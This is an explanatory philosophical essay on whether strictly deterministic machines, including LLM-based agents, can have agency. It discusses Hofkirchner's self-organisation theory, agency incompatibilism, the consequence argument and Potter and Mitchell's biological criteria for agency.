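# Can agency emerge from deterministic mechanisms? Strict determinism, self-organising systems and the debate over machine agency

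## Determinism, self-organisation and agency

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. People have it, and some biologists attribute it to single cells. Philosophers and systems theorists disagree about whether a machine can have it, and much of the disagreement is about determinism. Engineers build computers so that each state determines the next. Some writers conclude that no such machine can act, because an agent must have more than one option. Others hold that determinism in a system's parts does not rule out agency in the whole. Still others argue that machines lack something else, such as a body that maintains itself. The dispute draws on physics, biology and the philosophy of action, and several of its key terms mean different things in different fields.

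### Strict determinism

A system is strictly determined if its complete present state, together with its inputs and laws, allows exactly one next state. For a system that moves in steps, this amounts to a next-state function:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, i(t) is the input at that step, and f is the rule. For each pair of state and input, f always gives the same next state. The definition allows different states to lead to the same next state.

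The Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a small but complete example of a deterministic system. Each cell is live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. This rule is the function f, the pattern over the whole grid is the state s, and there is no input. Every run that starts from the same pattern has the same history.

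The definition of a deterministic system should include its inputs because few systems are closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would stay, because the starlight was still outside it. Philosophers therefore usually define determinism for the whole world. A computer, by contrast, takes input from people, but its state and inputs can strictly determine what it does whether or not those people's actions are themselves determined.

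Determinism and predictability are easy to confuse, but a system can have either without the other. The two ideas have been linked since 1820, when Pierre-Simon Laplace pictured an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future. Consider a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The same starting number always gives the same sequence, but a small gap between two starting numbers roughly doubles at each step, so sequences that start a millionth of a millionth apart are unrelated after about forty steps. Such systems, which mathematicians call chaotic, are fully determined, yet nobody who measures the starting point with finite precision can predict them for long. Conversely, a physicist can predict very accurately how much of a lump of radium will be left in a century, even if no law fixes when any particular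 atom decays.

A chaotic system can also look random or orderly depending on how closely one watches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, where every bounce off the obstacle widens the difference between two almost identical shots. An observer who notes every thirty seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in gets a sequence that looks random, but noting the ball's position to the nearest two-centimetre square ten times a second gives a sequence that is far from random. Grouping fine-grained states into coarser ones, known as coarse-graining, can thus hide a system's determinism.

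Causation is distinct from determinism. Determinism relates complete states of a system, while everyday causal talk relates events. A football match on television may cause a man to go to the fridge for a beer, but not if the phone rings with bad news first, and no one could list everything that might prevent it. So an event can have a cause that did not guarantee it. Wolfgang Hofkirchner, a systems theorist in Vienna, builds on this distinction with what he calls "less than strict determinism", in which a cause triggers a response but several responses are possible.

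### Chance and pseudo-randomness

A process involves true chance if the complete state beforehand leaves more than one outcome open. Chance is a feature of the process, not the result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* illustrates with a coin. Heads is the same outcome whether someone tosses the coin or lays it heads up, but only the toss produces it by chance. Even the toss may not involve true chance, because experimenters who control the throw precisely enough get the same face every time. Quantum physics offers better candidates. On the standard account, two atoms in identical states can decay at different times, and no hidden difference between them explains why. This is disputed, however, since Bohmian mechanics, a rival version of quantum theory, is deterministic.

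Computers mostly use pseudorandom numbers instead of truly random ones. The US standards agency defines a pseudorandom number generator as a deterministic process that takes a starting value, the seed, and produces a sequence that appears random under specified statistical tests. The widely used Mersenne Twister repeats itself only after 2^19937 − 1 numbers, but the same seed gives the same numbers on every run. A program that uses such a generator is still strictly determined if the seed counts as part of its state. Chance can still enter through the seed. Simple generators often take it from the computer's clock, and the moment somebody starts the program may be a matter of chance.

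### Self-organisation and emergence

Self-organisation is the formation or maintenance of order in a system through the interaction of its own parts, without an outside controller imposing it. For example, when a thin layer of oil is heated gently in a pan, heat passes upward through the oil while the liquid stays still. Once the temperature difference between bottom and top exceeds a threshold, buoyancy overcomes the forces that damp movement. Warm oil then rises in some places and cooler oil sinks in others, so the layer divides into a regular pattern of circulating cells, although the stove supplies only heat.

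If someone repeats the experiment, the liquid at a given spot may turn clockwise one time and anticlockwise the next. As far as the experimenter can tell, the same cause has had two different effects. But the complete microscopic state may still have allowed only one outcome each time, because disturbances too small to measure are enough to change the result, much as on the billiard table. It matters a good deal which of these descriptions one accepts for living things.

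The review *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2018) lists convection, flocking birds and the stripes on animal coats as examples of self-organisation, but finds "system", "organization" and "self" all hard to define, so it asks instead when the description is useful. Self-organisation is also not enough to make something an agent. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, points out that convection patterns in the sea and the atmosphere sustain ordered structures and dissipate energy, as organisms do, without anything like goal-directed behaviour.

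Order of this kind is a standard example of emergence, which has a weak and a strong form. In weak emergence, the whole has properties that no part has, but these properties follow from the parts. For example, "gliders" in the Game of Life are small patterns that travel across the grid although no cell moves. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau) reserves the term for cases where the derivation is too complex for any simple explanation, which excludes the roundness of a circle made of points. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) defines emergence as strong when truths about the whole cannot be deduced from truths about the parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Strong emergence does not require indeterminism. The philosopher C. D. Broad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, held in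 1925 that the parts completely determine emergent features that nobody could deduce from them.

### Goal-directed behaviour, agency and free will

Even a simple system can behave as if directed to a goal. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom and returns there if nudged, though nobody thinks it is trying to.

Agency requires more, though writers disagree about what. Artificial intelligence textbooks call anything an "agent" if it receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, argues for a narrower use, closer to that of philosophers, in which something is an agent only if things can be "up to" it. Ball, writing about organisms, adds a condition about where an agent's goal comes from. On this view, a programmed robot has only "pseudo-agency" because its goal is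 its designer's.

Free will is more demanding still. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for it: the system acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternative courses of action, and those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker does not. List separates free will from moral responsibility and consciousness. An ape may choose freely without being morally responsible, and a system could in principle meet the conditions without being conscious.

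In this scheme, free will requires alternative courses of action in addition to agency. The argument against machine agency makes such alternatives a condition of acting at all, so a critic may suspect that it tacitly applies the standard for free will to agency. List's view only partly supports this criticism, because List also thinks that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires already assumes that there were options to choose from.

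### A thermostat, a chess program, a bacterium and an AI agent

A thermostat might switch the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees, switch it off above 21, and leave it unchanged in between. This short mechanical description is its entire next-state function, though one can also say that the thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer.

A chess program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. List observes that two descriptions fit the program equally well. In the first, it has options, a goal, and a choice to make. In the second, it is a function that maps each board position to a unique next position, with no mention of options or choices.

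The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar, although it cannot steer. It swims straight for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. Receptors on its surface let it compare the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. When the concentration is rising, the cell tends to swim for longer before tumbling, so it gradually drifts towards the sugar. Ball reports that biologists still do not fully understand the mechanism of such behaviour and cannot wholly predict it from the stimulus. The bacterium also differs from the thermostat and the chess program in that it uses the sugar to build and repair itself.

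Some AI agents are built on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers first until the function predicts human-written text well, and then until its output scores well on tasks. Software splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the function. The function calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text. Generating a paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds.

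The model only produces text, so developers wrap it in an ordinary program that can act on its output. They add to the model's input a list of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or an email account, with a fixed format for requesting each. Whenever the output contains a request in that format, the wrapper carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a user asks for a software bug to be found and fixed. The model outputs a request for a file, and the wrapper pastes in the contents. The model then outputs a correction, which the wrapper applies before it runs the tests and pastes in the error messages. The loop continues until the model outputs a final answer instead of a request. Nobody specifies the sequence of steps in advance, and it changes with the test results.

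### The argument

The case against machine agency has a simple core:

1. Machines are strictly determined.
2. An agent must have more than one possible action.
3. A strictly determined system has only one possible action at any time.
4. So machines are not agents.

The conclusion follows only if "possible" means the same in steps 2 and 3. In step 3 it means possible given the complete state of the system. Step 2 is appealing because of ordinary cases, such as when people say that a diner could have ordered the fish, but they may not mean that this was possible given the complete state of the diner's brain.

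Only step 1 is specific to machines. Steps 2 and 3 apply to anything strictly determined, so if physics turned out to be deterministic throughout, the bacterium and its observer would, by the same argument, lack agency along with the thermostat. Anyone who uses the argument to deny agency to machines but not to organisms has to show that organisms are not strictly determined. The argument also conflicts with compatibilism, the view that free choice can exist in a deterministic world. List reports that almost 60 per cent of philosophers in a recent survey accept this view. If free choice includes agency, as it does on most accounts, every compatibilist must reject step 2 or step 3.

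Five positions respond to the argument. Hofkirchner, as discussed in Brunner's *What's Emergent in Emergent Computing?*, accepts every step but exempts self-organising systems, arguing that they select among responses their causes leave open. Agency incompatibilists, who hold that acting at all requires an open future, accept steps 2 and 3 for any system, so for them, whether the argument rules out machine agency depends on step 1. On Jaeger's view in *Why artificial "agents" are not (and won't be) proper agents* (2023), the argument is largely irrelevant, because algorithms lack the self-manufacture that lets living systems set their own goals. Daniel Dennett's followers deny step 2, since they hold that a system is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour well, however few futures are open to it. List grants steps 1 and 2 but denies step 3, arguing that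 a system whose parts have only one possible next state may still have several possible actions when described as an agent.

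## The case that strictly determined machines cannot be agents

Hofkirchner's case against machine agency grew out of his project to develop a single theory of information that would cover physics, biology, society and technology. He holds that information and agency arise only where a system responds to its surroundings in a way that those surroundings do not fully determine. Machines are strictly determined, so in his view they generate no information of their own and do not act.

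### Causes with one effect and causes with several

The argument begins with two kinds of causation. In a mechanism, each cause has one effect. If someone turns the first wheel of a clock, the angle of that turn determines how far the last wheel turns. Hofkirchner and his colleague Peter Fleissner contrasted this with self-organising systems in a 1997 article, *Actio non est Reactio* ("action is not reaction"), whose central passage Brunner quotes. The title contradicts Newton's law that action and reaction are equal. In self-organising systems, different inputs may lead to the same output and the same input to different outputs, because the system itself selects one of several possible reactions.

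In *causality*, a message to a mailing list on information science, Hofkirchner (1999) wrote that the distinction concerns reality, not whether observers can list all the relevant causes. It could otherwise be read as a remark about human ignorance, since people often see one cause followed by different effects when they have overlooked something. He regards mechanical causation as the special case in which there is no freedom of choice.

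Hofkirchner's *The Hidden Ontology* (2001) made the contrast part of a general theory of evolving systems. Hofkirchner holds that how the new relates to the old, and a whole to its parts, depends on how one conceives of causality and determinism. Brunner cites this article for the phrase "less than strict determinism".

Hofkirchner gives a fuller statement in his chapter of *Causality, Emergence, Self-Organisation*, a collection edited by Arshinov and Fuchs. He places less-than-strict determinism between the philosopher Karl Popper's two pictures of the universe, one that runs like clockwork and one as disorderly as a cloud. He argues that the past supplies necessary conditions for what comes next, but not always sufficient ones. His motto is "great oaks from little acorns", since an acorn is necessary for an oak but does not guarantee one. He also adopts Popper's idea of propensities, which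 are tendencies that make an outcome more or less likely without fixing it.

In an e-mail discussion with Fleissner and Hofkirchner, published in 1999 as *Is a Unified Theory of Information Feasible?*, the philosopher Rafael Capurro asked how indeterminacy could ever arise from determinacy. Hofkirchner agreed that this was hard to imagine and answered that the universe had never been strictly deterministic. On this view, strict determination is the exception and occurs only under certain circumstances. Engineers create such circumstances on purpose. Fleissner remarked in the same discussion that a unique and predictable reaction to each situation is the core feature of an automated assembly line or a PC.

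### From selection to agency

Hofkirchner (2013), in *Emergent Information*, connects selection with information through the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's definition of information as "a difference which makes a difference". Hofkirchner finds three elements in this definition. Something changes in a system's environment, the system responds by building some order in its structure, state or behaviour, and the change matters to the system because it serves a function in the system's self-organisation. A bacterium that swims on for longer when it meets more sugar would be an example, since it lives on the sugar. The new order then works as a sign that the system has made to stand for the change outside.

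Hofkirchner argues that if outside causes alone fixed a system's response, one could describe what happened entirely in terms of matter and energy, without mentioning information. Information is involved when the outside influence only triggers the response and the system itself contributes to the result. By selecting one response over others, the system distinguishes between them and shows a preference. Hofkirchner calls this act of distinguishing "information" and any system that performs it a "subject".

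In the Arshinov and Fuchs collection, Hofkirchner says that a subject of this kind needs only the smallest quantity of freedom to act. Elsewhere he speaks of "quasi-subjects" and "protosubjects" below the human level. He also counts the convection cells in a heated liquid as self-organising. By his definitions, a pan of hot oil has a rudimentary form of agency, while a chess program has none. Many people who deny agency to machines, including Ball, would not accept this. Hofkirchner does say that a subject directs its action towards an end, but it is hard to see what end the oil could have.

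### Computation and novelty

In the last step of the argument, Hofkirchner treats computation as a kind of deduction. The conclusion of a valid deduction contains nothing that was not already in the premises, and a calculation likewise leads from a starting point to exactly one end point. When a calculation models a real process, the starting point stands for the cause and the end point for the effect, so the model fits only processes in which the effect follows necessarily from the cause.

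Hofkirchner argues that an emergent quality cannot be deduced from earlier conditions, because it is something they did not contain and a deduction's conclusion cannot contain more than its premises. He infers that algorithms cannot produce anything new. In his view, generating information means bringing something new into being, so computers cannot generate information either. He concludes that machines "do not choose."

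The argument depends on what "new" means. The product of two large numbers may be new to everyone who reads it, although the numbers and the rules of arithmetic settled it in advance. Brunner points out that the only way to predict accurately what some programs will do is to carry out the same calculations, so the results can surprise even the people who wrote the programs. Hofkirchner means something stronger by "new", a result that nothing beforehand had settled. A strictly determined program yields nothing new in this sense, but saying so only repeats that the program is strictly determined. The comparison with deduction therefore gives no further reason to deny that machines choose.

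The claim that only mechanical processes can be formally described is also too strong. Mathematicians routinely write rules that give each state several possible successors, each with a probability. Such a rule describes an open process exactly, but it does not pick the successor, so a computer that follows the rule needs a source of chance.

Hofkirchner also answers the objection that some machines are probabilistic. He argues that the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic automata is misleading, because the "random numbers" in probabilistic automata are pseudorandom and come from strictly deterministic mechanisms. He cites a 1976 book by Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski on determinism and cybernetics in molecular biology to support this. At best, he says, probabilistic computing simulates processes that are less than strictly determined, but doesn't work as they do. His argument is sound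 for programs that compute their random numbers from a seed, but not for those that take them from physical noise in the hardware.

By 2023 Hofkirchner was applying the argument to large language models. He argued that they run on algorithms, and that an algorithm represents a cause-effect relationship that engineers have artificially restricted to one possibility. He denied that such systems have a self and expected that artificial general intelligence would not have one either. In his view, these systems become useful only as parts of social systems, in which people interpret their output. The random selection of tokens is consistent with this position as long as it is pseudorandom.

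### Engineering ethics and criticism of AI

Hofkirchner's distinction appears in guidance for engineers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional association, sponsored *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations that includes a chapter on classical ethics. Hofkirchner was involved in the committee that wrote this chapter, according to *Is there still a distinction between a Human and a Robot?*, a short article from BCSSS, a centre for systems science.

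The second version of IEEE's chapter *Classical Ethics in A/IS* criticises industry and policymakers for describing machines in human terms. The committee argues that this blurs the distinction between moral agents and moral patients, roughly those who act and those who are acted on. The committee equates this distinction with the one between "natural" self-organising systems and artificial devices that do not organise themselves. The BCSSS article traces the passage to Capurro's work, and the committee's reading list includes Hofkirchner's 2011 chapter "Does Computing Embrace Self-Organization?".

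The committee accepted that machines are autonomous in a weaker sense, since they can operate independently in certain contexts under rules people have given them. It also softened its warning about attempts to implant true morality and emotions in machines. In the second version, it called such attempts "both dangerous and misleading". In the later edition, where the chapter follows IEEE's *General Principles*, it wrote only that they blur the distinction and may lead people to expect human qualities of machines.

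The passage is evidence of Hofkirchner's influence but adds little support for his argument. The IEEE published the second version with a disclaimer that the recommendations were the opinions of committee members and not its own position. The committee also did not argue from determinism. It wrote that machines cannot "by definition" be autonomous in the way living beings are. It recommended starting any discussion of machine autonomy from John Stuart Mill, who believed that people have free will even though laws determine their actions. If Mill is right about people, strict determinism alone cannot rule out autonomy in machines.

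Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, makes a parallel argument that does not depend on a theory of self-organisation. For Rehak, agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a potential alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically. When ChatGPT answers the same question differently on two occasions, Rehak attributes the variation to random parameters that its developers deliberately built in, not to any agency of the system.

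Hofkirchner objects that the random numbers used in machines are not truly random. Rehak's objection would apply even to truly random numbers, because it concerns who put them there. But a developer who adds a random draw decides only that the answers will vary, not which one comes up, much as a referee who tosses a coin does not decide that it lands heads. Neither the developer nor the system decides the particular answer. So built-in randomness does not make the system an agent, but the fact that developers built it in does not show that the system is not one. Rehak's other conditions matter more, and whether a machine has intentions of its own is a separate question from whether it is deterministic.

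### Whether emergence requires indeterminism

Hofkirchner assumes that real novelty requires a break in strict determinism. Most emergentists, philosophers who believe in strong emergence, agree with Broad that it does not. Brunner and Bert Klauninger, who worked with Hofkirchner in Vienna, draw on a survey of emergentist theories by the philosopher Achim Stephan in their chapter of the Arshinov and Fuchs collection. They report that the mainstream answer to whether emergence requires indeterminism is "a clear no".

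They explain that a system built from well-understood elements may have a property that nobody could have deduced from them, but a second system with identical elements and structure will have the same property. The property was impossible to predict before it first appeared, yet it appears every time the conditions are the same.

Stephan's survey even includes a kind of determinism among the assumptions that all emergentists share, namely that a system's properties cannot change unless its parts or their arrangement change. This concerns the relation between parts and whole at a single time, so it does not settle whether the past fixes the future. Emergentists are therefore free to add indeterminism, as Popper and Hofkirchner do. Brunner and Klauninger also sympathise with indeterminism and propose an account of causality that is not strictly deterministic. But Hofkirchner cannot use emergent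 properties in nature as evidence that determinism is less than strict, because on the mainstream view a strictly determined world could contain them too.

Mainstream emergentism does not necessarily support machine agency, however. Brunner argues that the patterns in programs such as the Game of Life follow completely from the rules for the individual cells, so they are reducible. An emergentist who believes in determinism could therefore agree with Hofkirchner that such programs produce nothing truly new. This reasoning would apply equally to a program with several possible next states.

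In the same 2002 paper, Brunner considers whether a programmer could supply the missing indeterminism by adding a pseudorandom number to the rule that updates each part of a simulated system. Brunner doubts that this would achieve much. The system might end up in different states, but there is no logical reason to expect a new quality from what amounts to background noise. Theories of self-organisation associate incomplete determinism with critical points, when the system as a whole is about to form a new order. Noise in the parts is unrelated to what is happening in the whole, and it gives the whole no influence over them.

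This supports Hofkirchner's claim that random numbers do not turn a program into an agent. But Brunner's reasons also apply to true randomness, so they imply that having several possible outcomes is not enough for agency. The openness must also be connected in the right way to the state of the whole system.

Brunner suggests how a program might make that connection. It could measure the activity of the whole system and add random numbers only when that activity reaches a certain level. Brunner compares this with Popper's propensities, since the likelihood of an event would then depend on the situation. Language models already do something similar, because the probability of each possible next token depends on the entire text so far. With a truly random draw in place of the pseudorandom one, the system's overall state would set the odds but not the outcome. Hofkirchner would presumably maintain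 that such a system still does not select its response. If that is right, the system must lack something other than open options.

### The same input or the same state

Fleissner and Hofkirchner say that the same input may lead to different outputs. This could mean that outputs may differ when only the input is held fixed, or that they may differ even when the complete state of the system is held fixed too.

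In the first sense, it is true of many machines. The thermostat that acts only below 19 and above 21 degrees, for example, may have the heating on or off at 20, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. One input goes with two outputs because the output depends on the thermostat's state as well:

o(t) = h(s(t), i(t))

Here o(t) is the output at step t, and s(t) and i(t) are the state and input as before. The rule h gives exactly one output for each pair of state and input, but the same input can produce different outputs in different states. Any program with a memory can behave this way. The "undo" command in a word processor has a different effect each time, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently after a different conversation, even without random sampling.

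Determinism also allows different inputs to lead to the same output, which is the other half of the formula. Hofkirchner wrote in 1999 that self-organisation can occur only where there is no "bijective mapping" between causes and effects, meaning no rule that pairs each cause with one effect and each effect with one cause. A pocket calculator is deterministic but has no such rule, since 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both give 7.

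Some of Hofkirchner's statements fit this weaker sense. In 2013 he wrote that a system produces information as soon as the effects depend on the system as well as on outside causes, which is true of the thermostat. Similarly, whether the acorn grows into an oak depends on soil, rain and squirrels, so its uncertain future does not show that the complete state of the wood allows more than one outcome. In the discussion with Capurro and colleagues, Fleissner lists mathematical chaos as a source of indeterminism, although chaotic systems are strictly determined.

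Hofkirchner's conclusion about machines nevertheless requires the stronger sense, and he seems to intend it. He insists that the distinction concerns reality, not what observers know, and he calls the system's selection an "irreducible choice". On this reading, a system must be able to respond in more than one way from exactly the same state. A strictly determined machine cannot do this, however large its memory.

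He could also explain why a memory only appears to give a machine options. The present state of a program results from its initial state and all its inputs since then, so one can write its output as a function of those alone:

o(t) = H(s(0), i(0), i(1), ..., i(t))

A strictly determined machine has only one possible output for each complete history. The program's makers supplied the initial state and the rule, and the inputs came from its users and surroundings. On this view, the machine passes on what others have put into it and makes no choice of its own.

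However, the same formula may hold for a bacterium, which gets its initial state from its parent cell and its inputs from the water around it. Hofkirchner has to claim that it does not. Observing that bacteria respond differently to the same stimulus would not show this, because their internal states, like those of the heated oil, may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Hofkirchner's general picture of an open universe is also not evidence that organisms have more than one possible next state.

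Even if such evidence turned up, it would still be unclear in what sense the system selects its response. If its complete state, including its structure, history and preferences, leaves two responses possible, nothing about the system settles which one occurs. Irina Dobronravova, a philosopher from Kiev who also contributed to the Arshinov and Fuchs collection, describes such cases as random. She writes that a fluctuation "selects" one of two possible new forms of order at a critical point called a bifurcation. Hofkirchner wants something between necessity and chance. Propensities may seem to offer this because they can make one response likelier than the other, but a loaded die also favours one result without choosing it.

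Hofkirchner could instead rely on the part of his theory that says a difference must matter to the system itself. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the cell needs it to survive. The temperature of a room matters to the people in it but not to the thermostat, which will last just as long if they are cold. This criterion separates organisms from today's computers without any claim about how many futures are open. Bacteria would meet it even if they were strictly determined, and a computer that drew its random numbers from radioactive decay would still fail it. But Hofkirchner would then be denying agency to machines because they do not maintain themselves, which is close to Jaeger's view, rather than because they are strictly determined.

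## The case that agency needs an undetermined future

Agency incompatibilists agree with Hofkirchner that an agent must have more than one possible future, but they base this on the nature of action rather than on a theory of self-organisation. Their position grew out of the older debate about free will.

### The consequence argument

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument in that debate its standard form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). In outline, his "consequence argument" runs:

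1. If determinism is true, every human act follows from the state of the world in the remote past together with the laws of nature.
2. Nobody has any choice about the remote past.
3. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
4. If nobody has a choice about one fact, or about whether it leads to a second, then nobody has a choice about the second.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about any human act.

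Van Inwagen wrote Np for "p is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about whether p". Step 4 then becomes a rule of inference:

From Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to the rule in step 4. The rule does seem safe when applied to a volcano. If nobody has a choice about whether it erupts, or about whether an eruption will bury the village, then nobody has a choice about whether the village is buried. In the counterexample, a woman leaves a coin in her pocket. She has no choice about whether it fails to land heads, because she cannot make it land heads, and the same is true of tails. Together with a harmless rule about logical truths, step 4 implies that she has no choice about whether it lands on neither side. Yet she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen conceded the point and repaired the argument by redefining "no choice" so that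 nobody has a choice about p only if p would have been true whichever of their available actions people had taken.

David Lewis gave a different reply in 1981 that is harder to answer. Suppose determinism is true and a man keeps his hand on the table. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws of nature would have been slightly different. Lewis argued that the man may still have been able to raise it. That requires the ability to do something he would have done only if the laws had been different. It does not require the ability to break a law, as throwing a stone faster than light would. Incompatibilists respond that this is not a real ability. The two sides disagree about what "able" means, much as List and the critics of machine agency disagree about what "possible" means.

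### Acting as settling

The consequence argument allows that creatures in a deterministic world could act, though never freely. Helen Steward, a philosopher at Leeds, argues that they could not act at all. She defends this view, which she calls agency incompatibilism, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). According to Randolph Clarke's *Agency and Incompatibilism* (2014), the view applies to cows and spiders, and perhaps to earthworms.

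Most philosophers of action think an action is a bodily movement with the right mental causes. A woman wants tea and believes the kettle is in the kitchen, and these states cause her legs to move. On this "causal theory", determinism doesn't rule out action, because the desire and the movement can be links in a chain that goes back to the Big Bang. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, argues that the theory fails because a mental state can cause a movement in the wrong way. In a well-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip without meaning to. Defenders of the theory therefore add that the causation must happen "in the right kind of way", but Steward says every explanation of this phrase has been circular or open to counterexamples. The theory also fits badly with pacing,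 fidgeting and other things people do without any obvious desire to do them.

Steward starts instead from how people ordinarily think about agents. She cites developmental psychology research suggesting that infants as young as three months treat some things as sources of their own motion. People regard these things as having a point of view, wanting things and controlling their own bodies. They also assume, in her account, that no desire or decision is enough to produce an action, since the agent still has to act. For example, someone can firmly decide to get up and then stay in bed through weakness of will. An agent therefore has a "two-way power" to do something or not do it, and by acting it settles which happens.

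Determinism threatens this picture because, if the past and the laws already settle what will happen, the agent has nothing left to settle. Steward requires only that some description of the action, perhaps a very detailed one, picks out something the agent could have left undone. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but it can take one path or another, and pause more or less often.

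The argument depends heavily on the word "settle". The last penalty in a shoot-out settles the match because the other team would have won if the striker had missed. People would presumably still say it settled the match if they learned that the state of the world a century ago had fixed where the ball would go. In this sense, a later event can settle what earlier events already determined. Steward needs a stronger sense, in which nothing earlier guarantees the result, and a compatibilist can doubt that acting involves settling things in that sense. *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) is a sympathetic critique along these lines. It accepts Steward's case against the causal theory but maintains that compatibilists can do without that theory too. Clarke also finds Steward's main argument inadequate.

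The psychological research is evidence of how people think about animals, so it does not settle whether agency needs an undetermined future. People also see intentions in shapes moving on a screen. Steward grants that the ordinary scheme might be confused, but argues that we should assume by default that it tracks a real difference between animals and inanimate things, since it presumably evolved because it was useful. That is reasonable, but the difference could be that animals keep themselves alive or have goals, and recognising them would be just as useful if they were strictly determined.

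Steward also concludes that determinism is false. As *AJP Book Note*, a short review of her book, explains, she infers this from her argument that agency and determinism are incompatible. In an interview, *Free Will* (Steward and Law, 2023), she defends drawing a conclusion about physics from thinking about animals such as cats, on the grounds that physics never established universal determinism. She accepts that the laws of nature apply to her without exception but thinks they only constrain her actions and do not dictate them. She also thinks that astronomers' success in predicting the planets is a poor guide to everything else. She borrows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's example of a 100-dollar bill dropped in St Mark's Square, where nobody can predict its landing place. However, chaotic systems are just as hard to predict even though they are strictly determined, so the example is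 not evidence of an open future.

### Eight criteria

Even if acting requires an open future, we still need to explain how an animal uses one. In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell try to explain this biologically. Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist, later wrote *Free Agents* (2023), a book on the evolution of free will. They defend "agent causation", the idea that an organism as a whole can cause things. Three kinds of explanation seem to leave the organism out by attributing its behaviour entirely to its surroundings, to one of its parts, or to its particles. Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria that, taken together, are meant to rule out all three.

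They treat the criteria as matters of degree and do not assume that only organisms can meet them. The last column of the table applies the criteria to computers.

| Criterion | What it requires | Could a computer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and work that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | Partly. It has a case and uses energy, but people usually provide both |
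| Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects, which organisms do by constantly renewing themselves | Yes, but more as a rock lasts than as an organism does |
| Endogenous activity | Actions that begin inside the system, so that outside events alone do not fix them | Yes. A program can run on its own clock and stored data |
| Holistic integration | Parts that depend on each other so much that no one part causes the behaviour | To a degree, and artificial neural networks more than conventional programs |
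| Low-level indeterminacy | More than one possible next state, given the complete state of the parts | In its particles, if quantum physics is indeterministic. In its program, only with a physical source of chance |
| Multiple realisability | Behaviour that depends on patterns which many different micro-states can produce | Yes. Many slightly different voltages count as the same 1 or 0 |
| Historicity | A history of selection or learning that explains why the system responds as it does | Yes, if it has been through training |
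| Agent-level normativity | Things that are good or bad for the system as a whole | Doubtful. Its successes and failures matter mainly to people |

*E. coli* illustrates several of these. Biologists know the chain of molecules that runs from the bacterium's sugar receptors to the motor that drives its swimming. The cell's metabolic state constantly alters how this chain works, so the same sugar can have a different effect on a cell in a different condition. Experimenters get a simple sequence of cause and effect only by holding the rest of the cell constant. Potter and Mitchell take this as a reason to treat the whole cell, rather than the chain alone, as the cause of the behaviour.

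Historicity and normativity are meant to explain how a cell or an animal can have reasons. Sugar triggers a change in a bacterium's swimming, and the cell is built to respond this way because ancestors that swam towards food left more descendants. Potter and Mitchell conclude that sugar means something good to the bacterium, and that this meaning is part of the cause of what it does. This meaning belongs to the whole organism because natural selection favours or eliminates whole organisms. In animals that learn, rewards and punishments add to it within their lifetime.

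A trained neural network has a comparable history. Training adjusts it according to how well its output scores, which explains why it responds as it does. Potter and Mitchell mention survival and reproduction as examples of selection criteria, so their account leaves room for others. But a low score does not harm the network in the way that starvation harms a bacterium. Whether the network meets the last criterion depends on whether something can be good or bad for a system that is not alive.

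### What indeterminacy adds

Potter and Mitchell include indeterminacy in their account of agency because, if the complete state of an animal's particles fixed their next state, there would seem to be nothing left for the animal to do. They argue that, according to quantum mechanics, the state of a system gives only probabilities for what happens next. This leaves some "causal slack", and the way an organism is organised can narrow down the possibilities.

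Potter and Mitchell's main example is the nerve cell. A neuron fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, and often it makes no difference which signals they were or exactly when they came. "Enough signals" is a macro-state, and the particular patterns of signals that realise it are micro-states. The neuron still fires if one of these micro-states is swapped for another, but replacing the macro-state with a different one can change the outcome. They infer that the neuron's firing depends on the macro-state and not on which micro-state realises it.

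This reasoning applies equally to a strictly determined neuron, or to a transistor that switches on at any voltage above a threshold, so it does not require indeterminacy. Potter and Mitchell, in a chapter of Potter's thesis *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), use a computer to show that such control is commonplace. They point out that a computer's hardware and software constrain where its electrons flow, although the electrons obey the laws of physics throughout. If so, the organisation of a whole can control its parts even in a machine whose program has only one possible next state.

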